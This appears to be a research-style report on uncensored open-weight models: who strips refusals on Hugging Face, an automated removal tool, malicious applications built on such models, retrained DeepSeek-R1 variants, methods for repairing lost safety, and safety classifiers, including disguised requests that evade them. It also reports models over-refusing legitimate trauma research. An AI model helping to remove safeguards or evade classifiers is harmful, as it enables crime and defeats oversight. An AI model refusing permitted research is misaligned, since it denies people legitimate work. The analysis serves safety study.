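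An uncensored model is one whose refusal training someone has deliberately removed. Producers are the accounts that publish original uncensored models. Redistributors take models that someone else has altered and republish them in a compressed format, much as other repackagers do with ordinary models.

GPT-5 sorted each repository once and 10a Labs did not check a sample by hand, so nobody knows how many are in the wrong category. Producers who avoid the usual terms appear in the results only if they are among the 15 known accounts. The count is therefore probably more complete for busy producers than for occasional ones, which would make production look more concentrated than it is. The totals are also counts of repositories, not distinct models.

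### Many producers, few redistributors

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors. Of the producers, 24 per cent also redistributed models, so the two groups together contain about 1,800 accounts. Most producers (61 per cent) published a single uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31 per cent of the originals. One account published 192 models, or 5.5 per cent of the total.

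The work of redistribution is much less evenly divided, as the figures for the five leading accounts show.

| Redistributor | Copies | Share of all copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described team that takes requests from users | 2,905 | 35.6 |
| Account that looks for uncensored models | 936 | 11.5 |
| Student who converts models of all kinds | 364 | 4.5 |
| Community that converts models for one type of hardware | 218 | 2.7 |
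| Three-person automated conversion service | 127 | 1.6 |
| All others (at least 1,006 accounts) | 3,614 | 44.3 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every account's squared share, is between 0.143 and 0.150. The five largest accounts contribute 0.143, and the others can add at most 0.007 because none made more copies than the fifth-largest. Seven redistributors of equal size would give about the same index. The student also claims to belong to the team behind the largest account. Counting the student's account and the largest as one raises the index to between 0.174 and 0.181, equivalent to between five and six equal redistributors.

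For originals, the concentration index can only be estimated as a range from the published figures. If no producer made more than 192 models, the index is between 0.007 and 0.017, equivalent to between 60 and 145 producers who each made the same number of models. Copying is therefore at least eight times as concentrated as production.

Redistributors still have less power than a Linux maintainer, because they cannot stop a producer from publishing a model, and anyone who dislikes their choices can convert the original. The largest account leads because it has automated much of the work and answers requests, with about 3,000 public discussions so far. If it stopped, new copies would probably become scarcer for a while. 10a Labs saw no sign that redistributors plan their work with producers, who leave their models where others can copy them.

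Each original was copied an average of 2.4 times, but some producers' models were copied far more often. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model. The remaining originals averaged just under two copies each. That producer made 5.5 per cent of the originals, but its models accounted for about 22 per cent of the copies.

Redistributors also differ in how far they aim to spread uncensored models. The second-largest account chose models because their names or descriptions contained certain terms, while the student converts models in bulk, and some happen to be uncensored. 10a Labs estimates that uncensored models make up 80 per cent of the largest account's output and 6 per cent of the student's. The 6 per cent figure cannot be right as defined, because the student's 364 uncensored models are only 1.4 per cent of the more than 26,000 the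 student has published. The 80 per cent figure may also be unreliable.

### Why earlier studies give different figures

Two studies from 2025 tried to count these models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, using data up to September 2025. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 models in data from July 2025.

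According to the main text of Sokhansanj's paper, the top five accounts had 60.6 per cent of downloads of uncensored models. 10a Labs cites Sokhansanj as finding that the top 5 per cent of producers made 60 per cent of these models, which would make production look very concentrated. Both the preprint, which 10a Labs cites, and the published article describe the figure as a share of downloads. The "top 5 per cent" is an error in Sokhansanj's own abstract. Five per cent of the 1,303 accounts would be 65 accounts, and the top 20 alone had 85.8 per cent of downloads.

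The figure for models is lower, with the 20 most downloaded accounts hosting 54 per cent of the repositories. Sokhansanj does not separate producers from redistributors, and the busiest account, with 18.5 per cent of repositories, also leads 10a Labs' ranking of redistributors. When 10a Labs combines the two groups, ten accounts have 45 per cent of the model repositories. The two studies are therefore fairly close when compared on the same basis. They appear to conflict because a percentage was misquoted and because production and redistribution were mixed together.

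The index can be estimated from the shares in both studies.

| What is counted | HHI | Equivalent number of equal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Originals (10a Labs) | 0.007 to 0.017 | 60 to 145 |
| Originals and copies together (Sokhansanj) | at least 0.041 | at most 24 |
| Downloads of both (Sokhansanj) | at least 0.090 | at most 11 |
| Copies (10a Labs) | 0.143 to 0.150 | about 7 |

Much of the difference between the totals comes from how each study defines these models. Sokhansanj used search terms including "roleplay", which finds models for interactive fiction whether or not anyone removed their refusals, and kept doubtful cases. Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks proper safeguards, even if it never had them. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral. It had no refusal training to remove,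 so 10a Labs would not count it as an original uncensored model.

Lin and colleagues also used a different search method. They linked 17,104 candidate models to their parent models and training data, then trained a program on known examples to infer which of the others lacked safeguards. This method can identify uncensored models that aren't described as such. The program was right about 99 per cent of the time on models with known labels. It may be less accurate on the rest, because the known uncensored models were either listed in a directory or tagged as uncensored by their makers.

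Both 2025 studies tested some of the models, but 10a Labs did not. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0 per cent on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for five unaltered ones. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to 84 uncensored models, which answered 69 per cent without refusing, compared with 23 per cent for models with safeguards. A model's label is therefore a reasonable guide to its behaviour, though many uncensored models still refuse some requests.

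Compressed copies make up 75 per cent of the models that Lin and colleagues found and 66 per cent of the repositories that 10a Labs studied. About half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's data have a label that indicates compression. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed models answered almost as many harmful requests as the models they were made from (68 per cent, compared with 72 per cent).

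It is less clear how many people use the copies. Sokhansanj attributes only 10.1 per cent of downloads to compressed models, but the largest redistributor alone had 21.5 per cent of all downloads in the same data. Unless that account's users mostly downloaded uncompressed models, the labels must have missed many compressed copies, as Sokhansanj warns they may. The 10.1 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that most users download directly from the producers.

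The uncensored models in Sokhansanj's data had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, while one ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million. Download counts were missing for about a tenth of the repositories, but uncensored models were clearly a small part of what people downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025.

None of the three studies measures the whole supply, since each looked for models mainly on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues checked five other hosting sites and found a third of their models on at least one, usually copied directly from Hugging Face. 10a Labs' figures don't include those copies, and different accounts may lead on the other sites. Counts that rely on tags alone are lower. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 tagged models in July 2026, about half the number 10a Labs found four months earlier with a wider search.

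### What automation changed

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took specialist knowledge. In the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, described it as work for a senior data scientist. Then a developer released a free tool that automates most of the work. Schwartz said anyone with internet access and a cheap laptop could now do it.

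Production rose as soon as the tool appeared. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, so new ones were arriving about three times as fast as before.

Producers used the tool for 132 models in November 2025, a little over half of that month's output, and for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. If these proportions are right, the tool accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, and production by other methods also grew. But 38 per cent of all originals carry no information about which tool the producer used, so this tool's real share may be higher.

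Over the same months, companies released new models for people to alter, and more people had the software to run them at home. Deletions may also distort the comparison, because the count omits models that their owners or Hugging Face removed before 10a Labs collected its data, and older models had had more time to be removed. Still, a jump of this size within a month of the tool's release is hard to explain without the tool.

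Automation brought in newcomers and made some people far more productive. Users of the tool published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 and 3.5 for users of two older methods. Just under half of the tool's users stopped after one model, compared with about seven in ten people who used retraining methods. One account altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

These figures strongly suggest that more than a few people can remove a model's safeguards. The count of 1,055 producers includes only accounts that published such a model on one site and described it in recognisable terms. Some people may run several accounts, which would make the number of people lower, but the count also leaves out anybody who altered a model for private use. About 415 accounts became producers in less than five months.

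The argument is stronger for the largest models, because few individuals own the hardware they need, even if the software is free. But about 41 per cent of the repositories that 10a Labs found contain models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on an ordinary graphics card or laptop.

Before the tool appeared, Sokhansanj suggested that so few accounts dominate because making a reliable uncensored model takes expertise and resources, and because users prefer accounts with an established reputation. Automation has weakened the first reason. The second probably still holds, because a person choosing between hundreds of altered models can't easily tell which ones work well. Downloads may therefore stay concentrated among a few accounts even as more people produce these models.

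### Who alters models, and their reasons

Most producers and redistributors appear to be individuals or small teams. Sokhansanj reached that conclusion mainly from the names of accounts and repositories, which are weak evidence. For example, Sokhansanj describes the largest account as apparently one contributor, but 10a Labs reports that the account calls itself a team. Neither Sokhansanj nor 10a Labs tried to establish whether these people have employers or earn money from the work, so calling many of them hobbyists is only a reasonable guess.

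Some companies also publish or commission these models. Lin and colleagues found security companies that had published models for offensive cybersecurity (attacking systems) and used them in paid products. 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known producer. The service offers 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and charges for access to its uncensored ones. After it released the commissioned model, redistributors who also handle hobbyists' work published 73 compressed copies. The same people can therefore work both as volunteers and as suppliers to companies.

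Producers mostly alter whichever models are popular. In 10a Labs' data, Western developers made 57 per cent of the models that the repositories are based on, and Chinese developers made 38 per cent. Meta's Llama is the most common Western family, and Alibaba's Qwen accounts for four-fifths of the Chinese total. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has been a little under half since. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability because some leading producers still work mainly with Western models.

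The developer of the automated tool told NPR that he made it for a political reason. He objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, and fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. WYSU reports that he compared AI to a search engine and said that criminal use is a consequence of AI being a tool. He is also working to keep the automated tool available if hosting sites remove the models that people make with it.

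Users make similar arguments. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) sorts comments from a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. In 26 of the 34 comments on censorship, users argued that models should not be censored at all, and one of these users claimed that uncensored models reason better. In the other 8, users argued that uncensored models give a more accurate picture of people, good and bad. Censorship was a minor topic compared with openness as a business strategy, which users discussed in 94 comments.

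Another common complaint is over-refusal, which means that a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence, and the models refused 44 per cent of the requests on average. The most common stated reason was that the descriptions were too graphic, although the prompts explained that the work was research. Strong language in the interviews almost always led to a refusal, even when the survivors did not use the words as insults.

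Such cases explain why a researcher might want a model that refuses less often. They do not show that the researcher needs one that never refuses, since a developer could instead train a model to recognise legitimate research. But the researcher would have to wait for that model, while an uncensored one is available immediately.

Security work is the other legitimate purpose people mention most. Schwartz told NPR that uncensored models can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US government-supported counterterrorism research centre, said police might use them to simulate attacks. Hunter also worried about people with few social ties, because some altered models respond enthusiastically to violent plans. NPR's evidence of misuse is anecdotal, and includes a claim by a member of an extremist chat room that they had used an uncensored model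 to plan a bombing.

The models' descriptions suggest that sex is a more common motive than politics or crime. Lin and colleagues searched tags and descriptions for terms that indicate a purpose. The largest group, 44 per cent of the models, offered uncensored content in general. About 30 per cent mentioned adult role-play, 3.6 per cent offensive cybersecurity and 3.4 per cent medical advice or anatomy. Many had more than one purpose.

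### What people build with the models

A model's description shows what its producer expects it to do, but other people may use it differently. So 10a Labs searched GitHub for software that uses, recommends or defaults to an uncensored model, and found 1,643 applications. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, cybersecurity tools 16 per cent, document-processing programs another 16 per cent, and adult role-play and storytelling together about 6 per cent.

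10a Labs classified 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. These were for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It classified the other 1,232 as "ambiguous", meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. It had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises a user's own documents could be classified as ambiguous only because of the model it runs. 10a Labs points out that the developers deliberately chose a model without safeguards. That may be less true of applications that only recommend such a model as one option.

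Lin and colleagues reached a very different figure. Two security specialists spent a week reading 1,045 GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that used models on their list. They judged most of the applications benign and 14 (6 per cent) malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling.

Part of the gap between 6 and 25 per cent probably comes from the definition of an uncensored model. Lin and colleagues' list includes ordinary base models, which developers use for many kinds of harmless software. The 10a Labs data also extend several months later and cover many more cybersecurity tools (257), plus 9 programs for generating malware. Criminals and testers hired by companies to find weaknesses may use the same tools, so careful reviewers could disagree about how to label many of them. 10a Labs did not check its labels by hand, so the 25 per cent is best treated as a rough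 estimate.

Public code also gives incomplete information about commercial services. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, and classified 43 as offering malicious services. Adult role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 applications, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers searched for applications that advertised uncensored content, so these proportions do not apply to web applications in general. One paid service had more than 14,000 active users, some of whom wrote role-play prompts that implied child sexual abuse and tried to get around the service's rules against such prompts.

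Criminals also discuss uncensored models, but there is limited evidence of the scale. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned the models on their list. Most of the 32 advertised applications. In the others, experienced users explained how to build a local alternative to a paid criminal service. A local alternative has no company or customer list for investigators to find.

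Most of the GitHub applications seem to have few users. They average seven stars each, about 11,600 in total, and one group of 109 applications has more than a third of those stars. Some repositories may be abandoned weekend projects. The count of 411 malicious applications is therefore weak evidence of how many crimes people have committed with them.

Although developers can choose from thousands of uncensored models, one family powers 499 of the applications, or 30 per cent. 10a Labs attributes this lead mainly to the family's inclusion in a popular catalogue of ready-to-run models, which makes it very easy to install. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention that catalogue, while those for 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

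New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The climb began in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared. 10a Labs links this growth to the catalogue, which was becoming easier to use at the time. Developers already had more uncensored models than they needed but lacked a simple way to install one.

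## DeepSeek-R1: who retrained its safeguards after release

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before it answers. Hobbyists often remove safeguards from models that fit on a home computer, but R1 has 671 billion weights, and retraining it takes far more hardware. Companies made three versions with altered safeguards. Perplexity removed R1's political refusals. Microsoft removed them too, but added safety training. Huawei, working with Zhejiang University, tightened the model's restrictions, including the political ones.

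### Two American versions

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776 on 18 February 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776*. The company says in its model card, *R1 1776*, that it aimed to remove "Chinese Communist Party censorship" while keeping R1's ability to reason.

R1 sometimes evaded questions instead of refusing to answer them. In an example on the *r1-1776* page of Ollama, a service for running models on personal computers, R1 was asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. It ignored the question and recited the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. Perplexity therefore had to teach the model new answers as well as stop it from refusing.

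*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how Perplexity retrained R1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that are censored in China, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about them in several languages. The classifier picked out 40,000 prompts, and Perplexity discarded those that contained personal information. It then produced a factual answer to each remaining prompt, with the reasoning written out, and trained R1 on the prompts and answers. Perplexity has not disclosed exactly where the answers came from, as The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* points out, so outsiders cannot check how Perplexity decided what was factual.

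To test R1 1776, Perplexity put together more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised reply. Perplexity also reports that R1 1776 did about as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

Microsoft's version, MAI-DS-R1, became available on 17 April 2025, when GitHub (2025) added it to its model catalogue. The model card, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, lists two training datasets. Microsoft developed the first internally, with about 350,000 examples in several languages on topics where people had reported bias. The second has 110,000 examples of safe answers and refusals from Tulu 3, a public dataset by Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo. Ai2 thus contributed data for a Chinese model's safeguards but did not retrain the model itself.

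Microsoft used more than ten times as many examples as Perplexity, but did not need people to write the answers. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* entry in the Azure model catalogue, R1 generated the reasoning and answers for both sets. This suggests R1 already had much of the knowledge missing from its original answers.

Microsoft also tested R1 1776, which makes its results more useful than Perplexity's. It collected 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 had blocked. Both retrained versions responded to 99.3 per cent of them, or all but about 23. (In the model card, Microsoft writes that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked" 99.3 per cent, but this must be a slip, since the measure is the proportion unblocked.) Microsoft's version scored higher for answering the question asked.

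A second test used 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection whose topics include cybercrime, chemical and biological threats, harassment and copyright violations. MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than R1 or R1 1776. On general tests it matched R1 and slightly outperformed R1 1776, which had become much worse at school mathematics problems in Chinese. That decline conflicts with Perplexity's claim that its retraining had done no damage, although Microsoft had an interest in finding faults in a competing version.

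### A stricter Chinese version

Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025. DeepSeek and its founder had no apparent part in the project, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*.

The developers describe their method in Zhejiang University and Huawei's guide, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*. They first wrote training examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". The guide does not give the number of examples. Each example includes reasoning about safety as well as a safe reply, so the model learns to consider whether a request is acceptable before answering it. The developers trained R1 to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. Finally, they tested the model's safety and general ability.

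Huawei used 1,000 of its own Ascend chips for the training. Perplexity and Microsoft do not give comparable figures on their model cards. The total amount of computing also depends on how long the chips ran, but 1,000 chips is far more than a hobbyist could afford. Even running the finished model takes at least eight Huawei servers.

Huawei says DeepSeek-R1-Safe blocked nearly 100 per cent of common harmful requests. When testers disguised the requests, for example as role-play or in code, the rate fell to 40 per cent. Its overall score was 83 per cent, which Huawei called 8 to 15 per cent better than models such as Alibaba's Qwen-235B and the original R1. R1 must therefore have scored between 68 and 77 per cent, depending on whether Huawei meant percentage points. The retraining moderately improved a model that already blocked most of the test requests, and reduced its general performance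 by less than 1 per cent.

| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Perplexity | Microsoft | Huawei and Zhejiang University |
| Date | February 2025 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Political refusals | Removed | Removed | Strengthened |
| Other refusals | Not the target | Strengthened | Strengthened |
| Training examples | Up to 40,000 | About 460,000 | Number not given |
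| Main result | Answers 99.3% of blocked prompts (Microsoft's test) | Answers 99.3% of blocked prompts, with less harmful content than R1 | Blocks 83% of test requests, compared with 68–77% for R1 |

### Safeguards or censorship

Huawei's list of common harms includes "politically sensitive content" alongside toxic speech and incitement to illegal activities. Perplexity and Microsoft regard refusals to discuss politically sensitive subjects as a fault to correct.

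Much of the difference comes from Chinese law. Reuters reports that Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before companies release them to the public. Officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China test models by asking them about sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, according to a Financial Times report cited by Jackson (2025) in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*. A company that offered R1 1776 to the Chinese public would probably break these rules. Microsoft warns on its model card that answers about Chinese politics could conflict with local laws, and it leaves compliance to whoever runs the model.

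People who call these refusals censorship argue that the refusals protect a government from criticism rather than people from harm. Jackson also cites an American report from April 2025 that found DeepSeek suppressed more than 85 per cent of responses about human rights, democracy, Taiwan or Hong Kong. The refusals can also get in the way of ordinary work. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who wants to know how an invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's shares.

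Any list of what a model should refuse depends on someone's judgement and often on a country's laws. HarmBench, which Microsoft used to measure harm, includes requests that infringe copyright. Refusing to reproduce song lyrics protects the copyright owner's legal rights rather than anyone's physical safety, yet few people would call it censorship. Perplexity replaced the Chinese government's answers with ones it chose itself.

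These objections show that the line is hard to draw in some cases, but they don't show that refusing to discuss a historical massacre is the same as refusing to help with a chemical weapon. Microsoft's results are good evidence that developers can treat the two separately, since its version answered nearly all the political questions and fewer of the harmful requests. The tests on Perplexity's model card cover sensitive topics, mathematics and reasoning, so they do not show whether R1 1776 became more willing to help with dangerous requests.

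Who repaired DeepSeek-R1's safeguards and who removed them depends on whether political refusals count as safeguards. If a safeguard is anything meant to prevent harmful or forbidden output, they do count, and Perplexity removed safeguards, Huawei repaired them and Microsoft did both. If political refusals don't count, Microsoft and Huawei both made repairs, and Perplexity did not set out to remove any safeguards.

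### Why the fixes did not reach other copies

All three versions are separate models with their own files, so the official R1 is unchanged. Someone who downloads R1 from DeepSeek still gets the refusals that DeepSeek trained into it.

DeepSeek-R1-Safe shows how differently developers handle code and weights. The Zhejiang University team submitted its instructions and scripts to a Huawei code repository as a pull request, which Huawei merged. The altered weights were published as a new model on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models. Merging them into DeepSeek's repository would have replaced the original weights for everyone.

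As with IBM's Granite, existing derivatives did not receive the fixes. In November 2025, Hugging Face listed 285 retrained versions of R1, including Perplexity's R1 1776. R1 1776 had 25 derivatives of its own, including 12 quantizations and 11 retrained versions. Their makers built them from Perplexity's weights, so they started with its changes. The other 284 retrained versions of R1 did not get those changes, though their makers may have addressed political refusals themselves.

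Suppose a hospital had trained R1 on medical records in early February 2025 and later wanted Perplexity's changes. It could repeat the training on R1 1776, but it would need its original training data and enough computing power. It would also have to download about 1.3 terabytes, since each of the 671 billion weights takes up two bytes. Merging Perplexity's changes into its own weights might avoid the retraining, with the usual risk that the two sets of changes would interfere with each other. Either way, the hospital would have to test the result for medical accuracy and for refusals.

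In one month of autumn 2025, Perplexity's R1 1776 was downloaded 57,030 times from Hugging Face, about 200 times as often as Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, which had 284 downloads. This does not prove that users prefer a model without added safety training, because Perplexity published two months earlier and some people may have used Microsoft's version through a cloud service without downloading it. Ollama recorded another 405,500 downloads of R1 1776 by June 2026, including downloads of a smaller version with 70 billion weights, which many more people can run.

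Hugging Face's figures don't include downloads of DeepSeek-R1-Safe from ModelScope. DeepSeek was among the most downloaded developers in the figures from Longpre and colleagues, and R1 was its best-known model, so even R1 1776 probably reached only a small fraction of R1's users.

No provider on OpenRouter has run Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025, less than eight months after its release, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can still run it, but people who relied on a provider would have had to choose another model.

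DeepSeek had meanwhile released a new version, R1-0528. Moneypenny (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, lists deeper reasoning and better test results as the main improvements. Microsoft's cloud customers took it up quickly, and deployments grew four times as much as R1's had. DeepSeek alone decided which requests the new model, as released, would refuse. Perplexity's and Microsoft's earlier retraining did not carry over automatically, though both companies could have reused their training data. In June 2026 Microsoft introduced its own reasoning model, which it trained without using other laboratories' models as teachers (Microsoft AI, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, 2026).

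### Losing refusals by accident

The hospital in the example might also weaken R1's refusals by accident, since even training on harmless data can weaken them. Researchers usually measure this effect with the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer.

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) retrained five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. They trained a fresh copy of each model on each of four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news articles by subject or judging whether a film review was positive, using 9,000 examples per task. The average attack success rate rose from 32.2 to 39.9 per cent. The increase was largest for Qwen3-1.7B, at about 13 percentage points, and close to zero for GLM-4-9B, another Chinese model, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

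To repair the models, Wang and colleagues first made a copy of the original model less safe. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make this copy behave like the original again. The adapter holds roughly the difference between the safer and less safe versions of the model. The researchers kept the parts of the adapter in the layers that responded most strongly to harmful requests and attached them to each retrained model. The only further training set one number per layer, which controls how strongly the adapter acts there.

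The repair lowered the average attack success rate to 28.4 per cent, slightly below the original level. Accuracy on the four tasks was almost unchanged, at 90.1 per cent. One adapter can work for many derivatives, but only if they share the same internal structure, so an adapter for Llama would not fit R1.

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that other people had retrained and published, for purposes including financial reasoning, clinical medicine and Korean. The average attack success rate was 44.5 per cent for the originals and 53.8 per cent for the retrained versions. Nine of the ten had become less safe, while one retrained for Russian had become safer. Their repair method, also called NeST, reduced the average to 0.8 per cent.

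NeST changes a small part of the model's existing weights. It identifies the neurons (individual units within the model) that are most active when the model processes a harmful request, and groups those that behave alike. It then trains one shared adjustment for each group and leaves the other weights unchanged. For the ten original models, this meant training an average of 0.4 million values, compared with 7.6 billion for full retraining. The same groups can be reused to repair a derivative without another search.

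### Why the two results are not comparable

The two teams tested different things, so the figures of 28.4 and 0.8 per cent do not show that NeST works 35 times better.

| | SafeGene | NeST |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained models | The researchers' own | Ten published by other people |
| Harmful requests | Three standard sets | 1,000 disguised requests from one set |
| Model that judged the answers | Beaver-dam-7B | Qwen3Guard |
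| Attack success before retraining | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| After retraining | 39.9% | 53.8% |
| After repair | 28.4% | 0.8% |

The measured rate of unsafe answers can depend more on the judge than on the repair. Wang and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3.5-Flash, judge a sample of the answers from their retrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. It rated 80 of 2,400 answers unsafe, or 3.3 per cent, whereas the first judge had put the same models' rate at 42.9 per cent. After the repair, the second judge rated 11 answers unsafe, or 0.5 per cent, which looks similar to NeST's result. The first judge's figure was still 32.5 per cent.

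Behrouzi and colleagues also took the harmful requests in their main training set from the same collection as their test requests. The training requests were direct, the test requests were disguised, and none appeared in both sets, but the two sets may still have had more in common than requests from unrelated sources. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score. NeST's training data includes harmless questions with helpful answers to discourage blanket refusal, but the attack success rate alone cannot show whether this worked.

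Ordinary retraining can make a model too cautious as well as too compliant. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026), two researchers at a Japanese government research institute, tested public derivatives of two small models with 12,538 prompts and measured unnecessary refusals as well as safety. The derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's official version. That average includes Meta's own base model, which lacks the later training that teaches the official version how to respond. Excluding that model, the loss is about 3.1 points. The derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B were on average no less safe than the original, but they refused harmless requests more often.

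Han and Takahashi made one small patch for each original model and applied it to all of that model's derivatives without further training. The patch for Llama raised the group's safety score by 8.5 points with little effect on unnecessary refusals or general ability. For Qwen, safety gains came with more unnecessary refusals and a larger loss of general ability. They warn that people could misuse published patches like these.

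### Who could apply a repair

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that more than thirty repair methods exist. Researchers typically test each method on their own damaged model, with their own judge, so a developer with a newly retrained model cannot easily choose between them. Seth and colleagues consider this a barrier to adoption and have published software that runs many of the methods under the same conditions. Perplexity, Microsoft and Huawei had all altered R1 by more conventional retraining before SafeGene and NeST appeared.

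Some of the methods work only during retraining, so only people who still have the training data can use them. Others need just the retrained weights and one or two reference models, and take seconds to apply. With a small model, almost anyone could make that kind of repair, including a company that had downloaded a derivative from a stranger. But Seth and colleagues think the person who retrained the model is usually best placed to find and repair the damage, because the damage is in that person's version and not in the original. NeST is instead intended for companies that host models for others, whose users never receive the weights and so cannot undo a repair.

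## Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and other separate safety filters

A company can run a safety classifier alongside a retrained model that has lost some of its refusals, instead of repairing the model. Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and others publish open-weight safety classifiers, most of which are language models themselves.

### From request to verdict

When someone types a question into a company's chatbot, the company's software can put it into a template and send it to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, before the main model receives it. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation so far and an instruction to assess only the last message. Llama Guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" and the codes of the violated categories, such as S7 for privacy.

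The classifier only gives a verdict, so the company's software has to read it and either pass the question on or show the user a standard refusal. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard* describes this step for Alibaba's classifier, which has three verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. The software lets only safe messages through on the strict setting, and also lets controversial ones through on the looser setting. If it can't find a verdict in the classifier's output, it blocks the message.

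If the question passes, the main model writes an answer, and the company can run the classifier on the answer too. This check usually needs the question as well, because "yes, twice a day" may be good advice about brushing teeth but dangerous advice about a drug. The two checks can give different results. In an example from Qwen, a request for bomb-making instructions is unsafe, but the reply is safe because it is a refusal. Alibaba also makes a version that checks an answer while the main model is still writing it.

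The classifier's one-word verdict comes from probabilities. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compares the probabilities that a classifier gives to its two possible verdicts:

score = P(unsafe) / [P(unsafe) + P(safe)]

If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.60, the score is 0.33. A company that blocks everything above 0.5 would let this message through, and one that blocks everything above 0.3 would stop it. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

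### Fixed categories and written policies

To build a traditional classifier, a developer labels thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and trains a model on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier never receives the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from the examples. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier.

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 sorts messages into 14 categories of harm, including violent crimes, defamation and specialised advice. Meta's template has a space for the list of categories, so a company that offers legal advice could leave out specialised advice. Adding a category is less reliable, because Meta trained Llama Guard on examples of its own categories. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists all four generations of Llama Guard as not supporting custom categories.

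OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for deployers who want to write their own rules. It takes a policy and the content to check, and produces its reasoning and a conclusion. A video-game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it without retraining the model. The model has no default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on another classifier, had to supply one to test it.

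OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about each message takes time and computing power. For some subjects, OpenAI itself runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to a similar reasoning tool. In some launches, this kind of reasoning has used up to 16 per cent of total computing power.

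Long policies are another difficulty. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations with policies that other language models had written. Models had to list exactly the rules that each conversation broke. When each policy had about 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got the whole list right 38.6 per cent of the time. This fell to 2.0 per cent when the researchers added exceptions and conditions, which brought the average to about 29 rules. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 scored 35.3 per cent on these longer policies.

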